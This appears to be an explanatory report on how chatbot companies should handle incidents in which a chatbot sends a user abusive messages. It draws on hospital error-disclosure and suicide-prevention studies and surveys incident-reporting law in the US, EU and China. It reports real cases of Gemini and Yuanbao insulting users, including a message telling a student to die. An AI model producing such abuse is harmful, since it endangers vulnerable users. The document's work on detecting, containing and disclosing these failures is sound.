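Some hostile messages will get past any safeguard. The company then has to receive the report, preserve the log, check on the user, find out who else received such a message, contain the fault, explain it and publish an account. That order suits a single past message, but if the chatbot is still sending abusive messages, the company has to contain the fault first.

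No one seems to have tested these steps at a chatbot company. The best evidence comes from hospitals, which have decades of experience handling their own mistakes.

### Receive the report and preserve the log

The Gemini message and the January Yuanbao insults became known through public posts. To learn of such messages sooner, a company needs a report button beside each reply and a way for people other than the user to report them. Someone in crisis may never press the button, but a sister or parent who sees the message might report it.

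When first replying to a complaint, a support agent should not ask what the user typed to provoke the chatbot. In the emergency department recordings that Bergen and colleagues studied, patients had to defend their accounts against staff who doubted them. The agent's question would put the user in the same position, and the agent can check the log instead.

A useful log includes the whole conversation, the model version, the company's hidden instructions to the model, any notes from earlier chats and the output filter's result. The model picks each word partly at random, so asking the same question again will probably produce a polite reply, which proves little. With the full log, engineers can restart the conversation just before the abuse and generate thousands of replies. If 50 out of 1,000 are hostile, something in the conversation triggered the abuse, and the engineers can delete parts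 of it until the abuse stops. If none of 10,000 is hostile, the rate of hostile replies at that point is probably below 3 in 10,000. That rules out a strong trigger, but not one that made abuse much more likely than usual. Chatbot companies have an advantage here over hospitals, which cannot rerun a patient's stay.

### Check on the user

Several trials have tested whether brief messages help people after a suicidal crisis. Motto and Bostrom (2001), in *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention*, studied 843 people who had been in hospital because of depression or suicidal thoughts and had refused further treatment. Some received short letters of concern at least four times a year for five years, and the others were not contacted. Fewer people in the letter group died by suicide during the first two years, but the difference then shrank and had disappeared by year 14.

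In *Postcards from the EDge project* (2005), Carter, Clover and colleagues sent eight postcards over a year to some of 772 Australians whom a hospital had treated after self-harm. Of those sent postcards, 15.1% came back after harming themselves again, compared with 17.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the postcard group had about half as many repeat episodes in total (rate ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.87), so the postcards may mainly have helped people who would have come back several times.

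*Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* (Milner, Carter and colleagues, 2015) pooled 12 studies and found the same pattern. The number of repeat episodes per person fell by a third (rate ratio 0.66, 0.54 to 0.80). The reductions in the odds of any repeat episode (odds ratio 0.87, 0.74 to 1.04) and of death by suicide (odds ratio 0.58, 0.24 to 1.38) were not statistically significant.

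Even a small benefit could matter. In the earlier estimate, about 482 people a year who had recently had serious suicidal thoughts received a hostile message, and about 80 of them would have attempted suicide within the year anyway. If contact reduced their odds of an attempt by 13%, there would be about nine fewer attempts, more than the estimated 0.8 to 6 caused by the messages. This is a best case, because in the trials a health service repeatedly contacted patients it knew to be at risk. A company would be writing once, as the source of the abuse, to someone it may know only by an email address.

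A company does not have a clinician's duty of care and cannot assess or treat anyone, so it should not ask probing questions when nobody is ready to act on the answers. It can still send a short note that needs no reply, such as "Yesterday our chatbot sent you an abusive message. You did nothing to cause it, and we are sorry. If it is still bothering you, you can write to a member of our staff here or contact a helpline." The company should include "You did nothing to cause it" only if the chat log supports it.

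If the user has no account, the note can appear in the conversation itself. The company could also hide the abusive text behind the apology, so that a user who goes back to reread it sees the apology first. A notification on a locked phone is a poor choice because other people may see it. If the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, a trained person should write the note, and a feature such as Trusted Contact may apply if the user had set it up.

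### Find the other recipients and contain the fault

A company can call a message isolated only if it has looked for others. Suppose that *m* other people received similar messages and that a search has a chance *f* of finding each one. If the chances are independent,

chance of finding none = (1 − *f*)^*m*.

How much a company can conclude from finding no other cases depends on how it searched. If it checks every reply with software that recognises 95% of abuse, and there is one other case, the chance of missing it is only 5%. If it runs the same software on a random 1% of replies, *f* is 0.0095, and finding nothing is compatible with up to about 314 other cases.

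To contain the abuse, the company can block one conversation, tighten the output filter, switch off a feature, go back to the previous version of the model or take the chatbot offline. The narrowest measure that stops the abuse is usually best, because taking the chatbot offline also removes the support that some users get from it.

### Apologise and explain

Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2003) held focus groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors for *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors*. Patients wanted to know what had happened, why, what the hospital would do about the consequences and how it would prevent a repeat. They also wanted an apology. Doctors agreed that patients should know about harmful errors, but they chose their words carefully and often didn't say that there had been an error. They also worried that an apology could expose them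 to a lawsuit.

After the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, according to Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) in *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program*. The study compared the periods before and after the change, and claims may have been falling across the state. An apology alone seems to achieve less. In *“Sorry” Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that laws preventing patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence did not reduce malpractice suits.

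Hospitals use *root-cause analysis* to find out why an error happened. A team reconstructs the events and recommends changes, but the results have been disappointing. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues reviewed 302 of these analyses from one American institution. The most common recommendations were training, changes to a process and reminders of existing policy, and the same types of event kept happening. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr and colleagues also object to the name because it encourages teams to look for a single cause.

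A hostile message has at least two causes: the model wrote it, and nothing stopped it from reaching the user. Only adding "be polite" to the model's instructions is a weak fix, like reminding staff of a policy. The company can rerun the conversation after each change to check whether the change worked.

Both companies' explanations fall short of these standards. Neither "non-sensical" nor "low-probability anomaly" identifies a cause, and a company that does not know the cause can say so. Tencent also gave no figure for the probability. If one reply in 100 million were hostile, as assumed earlier, ChatGPT's users would still receive 175 hostile replies a week.

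### Publish an account

A useful public account would say what the chatbot did, which version did it, whether the user had provoked it, how the company searched for other cases, what it knows about the cause, why the filter failed and how it tested the fix. This can be short. With invented details, it might read:

> On 3 March our chatbot told a user to die during a conversation about homework. Nothing the user wrote invited this. We checked all 2 billion replies from that week with software that catches about 90% of such messages, and found two more. All three came after more than 40 exchanges, and we do not yet know why. Our filter missed them because it screened only for threats. We have changed the filter, and the new version stopped every abusive reply when we reran the three conversations 100,000 times. We have apologised to all three users.

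An outsider could find a specific claim to question in almost every sentence of this account, but not in the phrase "isolated incident". A company that fears such detail would help people provoke abuse on purpose can leave out the exact trigger and publish the rest.

### How Google and Tencent responded

The table covers only what is public, so either company may have done more in private.

| Step | Google, November 2024 | Tencent, January and February 2026 |
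|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Answered journalists and posted on X | Replied to the January complaint the next day |
| Preserve the log | Did not mention its logs | Said it had checked them in January |
| Check on the user | No public sign of it | Public apologies, but no public sign of further contact |
| Find other recipients | Called the incident isolated without describing a search | Called the fault rare without giving a count |
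| Contain the fault | Moved to stop people sharing or continuing the conversation | Promised technical fixes, but a second case followed within weeks |
| Explain it | "Non-sensical" | A rare anomaly, then abnormal output in multi-turn use |
| Publish an account | Brief statements | Brief statements |

Tencent treated the people affected better than Google did. It apologised both times, and in January it cleared the user of blame. Google's statement to CBS News contained no apology. Google's containment was more specific, and it was needed because people who continued the shared conversation had posted further hostile drafts.

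TechNode reported that Tencent began an internal review in January and pledged technical upgrades to prevent similar incidents. The February insult came during image editing instead of coding, so the January fix may have been too narrow, or the two faults may have been unrelated. Tencent has not published enough information to tell. Neither company gave evidence of how many people its fault affected.

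### What the law requires in the United States

Most of the relevant American laws cover *companion chatbots*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines these as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots offered only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, so Gemini might fall under it even when a student uses it for homework. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

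SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A message that tells a user to die suggests that the protocol failed, but not that the company had none. From July 2027, companies must also send the state an annual report, limited to their protocols and the number of crisis referrals their chatbots made. A case like Vidhay Reddy's would not appear in it, because he expressed no suicidal thoughts and so gave the chatbot no reason to refer him. Users can sue only if a violation of the law injured them.

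California's newer statute, Adam's Law, applies to children, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters (2026), companies that allow children to use their chatbots must let third parties report safety incidents to them directly. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The state's Attorney General must open a public complaints system by January 2028. The law covers psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so it might not cover an insult that is dangerous only to a child already in crisis.

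New York's AI companion law requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts that users express (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. A second law, which the governor signed in October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of feature for minors, including encouragement of self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports penalties of up to $25,000 and a public website for complaints. The state could also sue to shut a chatbot down, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

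*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, three of which were in force. All 12 laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts in what the user writes. A chatbot's unprompted insult to a user who has disclosed no such thoughts would not trigger the detection protocols.

### The EU and China

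The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select staff, but an ordinary consumer chatbot is not normally one of them. Article 73 also does not apply yet. The Commission had planned to start applying it in August 2026, but according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed some of the Act's duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028.

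Article 55 is more relevant, because the models behind the largest chatbots probably count as posing systemic risk. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the definition DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious only if it led, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health or another listed harm, such as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A few days of distress would hardly qualify as serious harm to health.

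China's rules on humanlike chatbots are the only ones described here that mention verbal abuse. They forbid providers to generate verbally abusive content that damages users' dignity and mental health. Digital Policy Alert gives 15 July 2026 as the date they take effect, which is after both Yuanbao episodes. IAPP notes that the rules exempt services used as work assistants, so they might not cover an insult over a coding request. It lists the maximum fine as 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000).

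| Law | Status in December 2026 | Effect of one abusive message with no known injury |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | No report |
| California, Adam's Law | Most duties start in July 2027 | No report to the state, but others could report a message to a child to the company |
| New York, companion law | In force | No report |
| New York, law for minors | Starts in January 2027 | Possible penalty if the message encouraged a minor to self-harm |
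| EU, Article 73 | Delayed | No report, as a consumer chatbot is not normally high-risk |
| EU, Article 55 | In force | No report, unless the message caused one of the listed harms |
| China, humanlike chatbots | In force | Possible breach, if the rules cover the chatbot |

If the Gemini message appeared today, it would probably not trigger a mandatory incident report under any of the American or EU laws. Thresholds that depend on known injury also favor companies that never check on their users, because those companies will seldom learn that they have reached one. Requiring companies to report messages based on their content, such as any instruction to die, would remove that advantage. It would also produce many reports about people who came to no harm, so regulators might prefer a quarterly count to a separate report for each message.

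### How fast to respond

The response times below are proposals for the four severity tiers. No study supports the exact deadlines.

| Tier | Fault | User | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix in the next release | Automatic apology | Review in groups |
| 2 | Fix in the next release, or the same day if the abuse continues | Apology with a way to reach a member of staff | Review in groups |
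| 3 | Contain the same day | Note within a day, with sources of help | Investigate individually |
| 4 | Contain at once, and withdraw the model if nothing narrower works | Contact from a trained person as soon as possible | Investigate individually, with outside clinicians |

Under this scheme, a fix for the January Yuanbao insults (tier 2) could wait for the next release once the company had checked that the insults had stopped. The Gemini message (tier 3) would need same-day containment, perhaps by blocking the conversation and tightening the filter while staff searched for other recipients. For individual investigations, a reasonable model is the National Patient Safety Foundation's advice that hospitals start within 72 hours and finish in 30 to 45 days.

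Same-day containment will usually come too late for the first recipient, but it protects later ones. In the earlier example of a faulty release that made one reply in 100,000 hostile, ChatGPT's users would receive about 1,000 hostile replies an hour. On the same assumptions, these replies would add one suicide attempt about every 11 hours if the relative risk was 1.13, or every hour and a half if it was 2. Going back to the previous version overnight would be well worth the disruption.

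A tier 4 case does not always justify withdrawing the model. If, over several weeks, a chatbot has encouraged one user to die, that user needs help at once and the conversation must stop, but other users may be in no danger. Withdrawal makes sense when the fault affects many conversations and neither adding a filter nor restoring an earlier version can stop it.

### How to report a case without spreading the abuse

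CBS News put part of the Gemini message in its headline and printed all of it in the article, so many more people read it there than in the original chat. No study has measured whether reading such a message second-hand does harm. Reading it second-hand is probably less dangerous than receiving it, because the reader knows it was meant for somebody else. But printing it in full goes against the WHO's advice not to present suicide as a solution or give such material prominence.

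Journalists can usually describe the message instead of quoting it, for example by writing that the chatbot called a student a burden and told him to die. That conveys how serious the message was without the repetition and rhythm that make the original memorable. The headline, social media preview and image should leave out the abuse. The article should say where to find help and not speculate that the message would have killed a more vulnerable reader.

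There is a good argument for keeping the full text available somewhere. Readers could see that "non-sensical" was a poor description only because they could read what Gemini had written. A newspaper can put the transcript behind a clear warning, and a company can give it to researchers on request. Both should remove personal details and ask the user before publishing, because a person who reported the message privately may not want it in the news.
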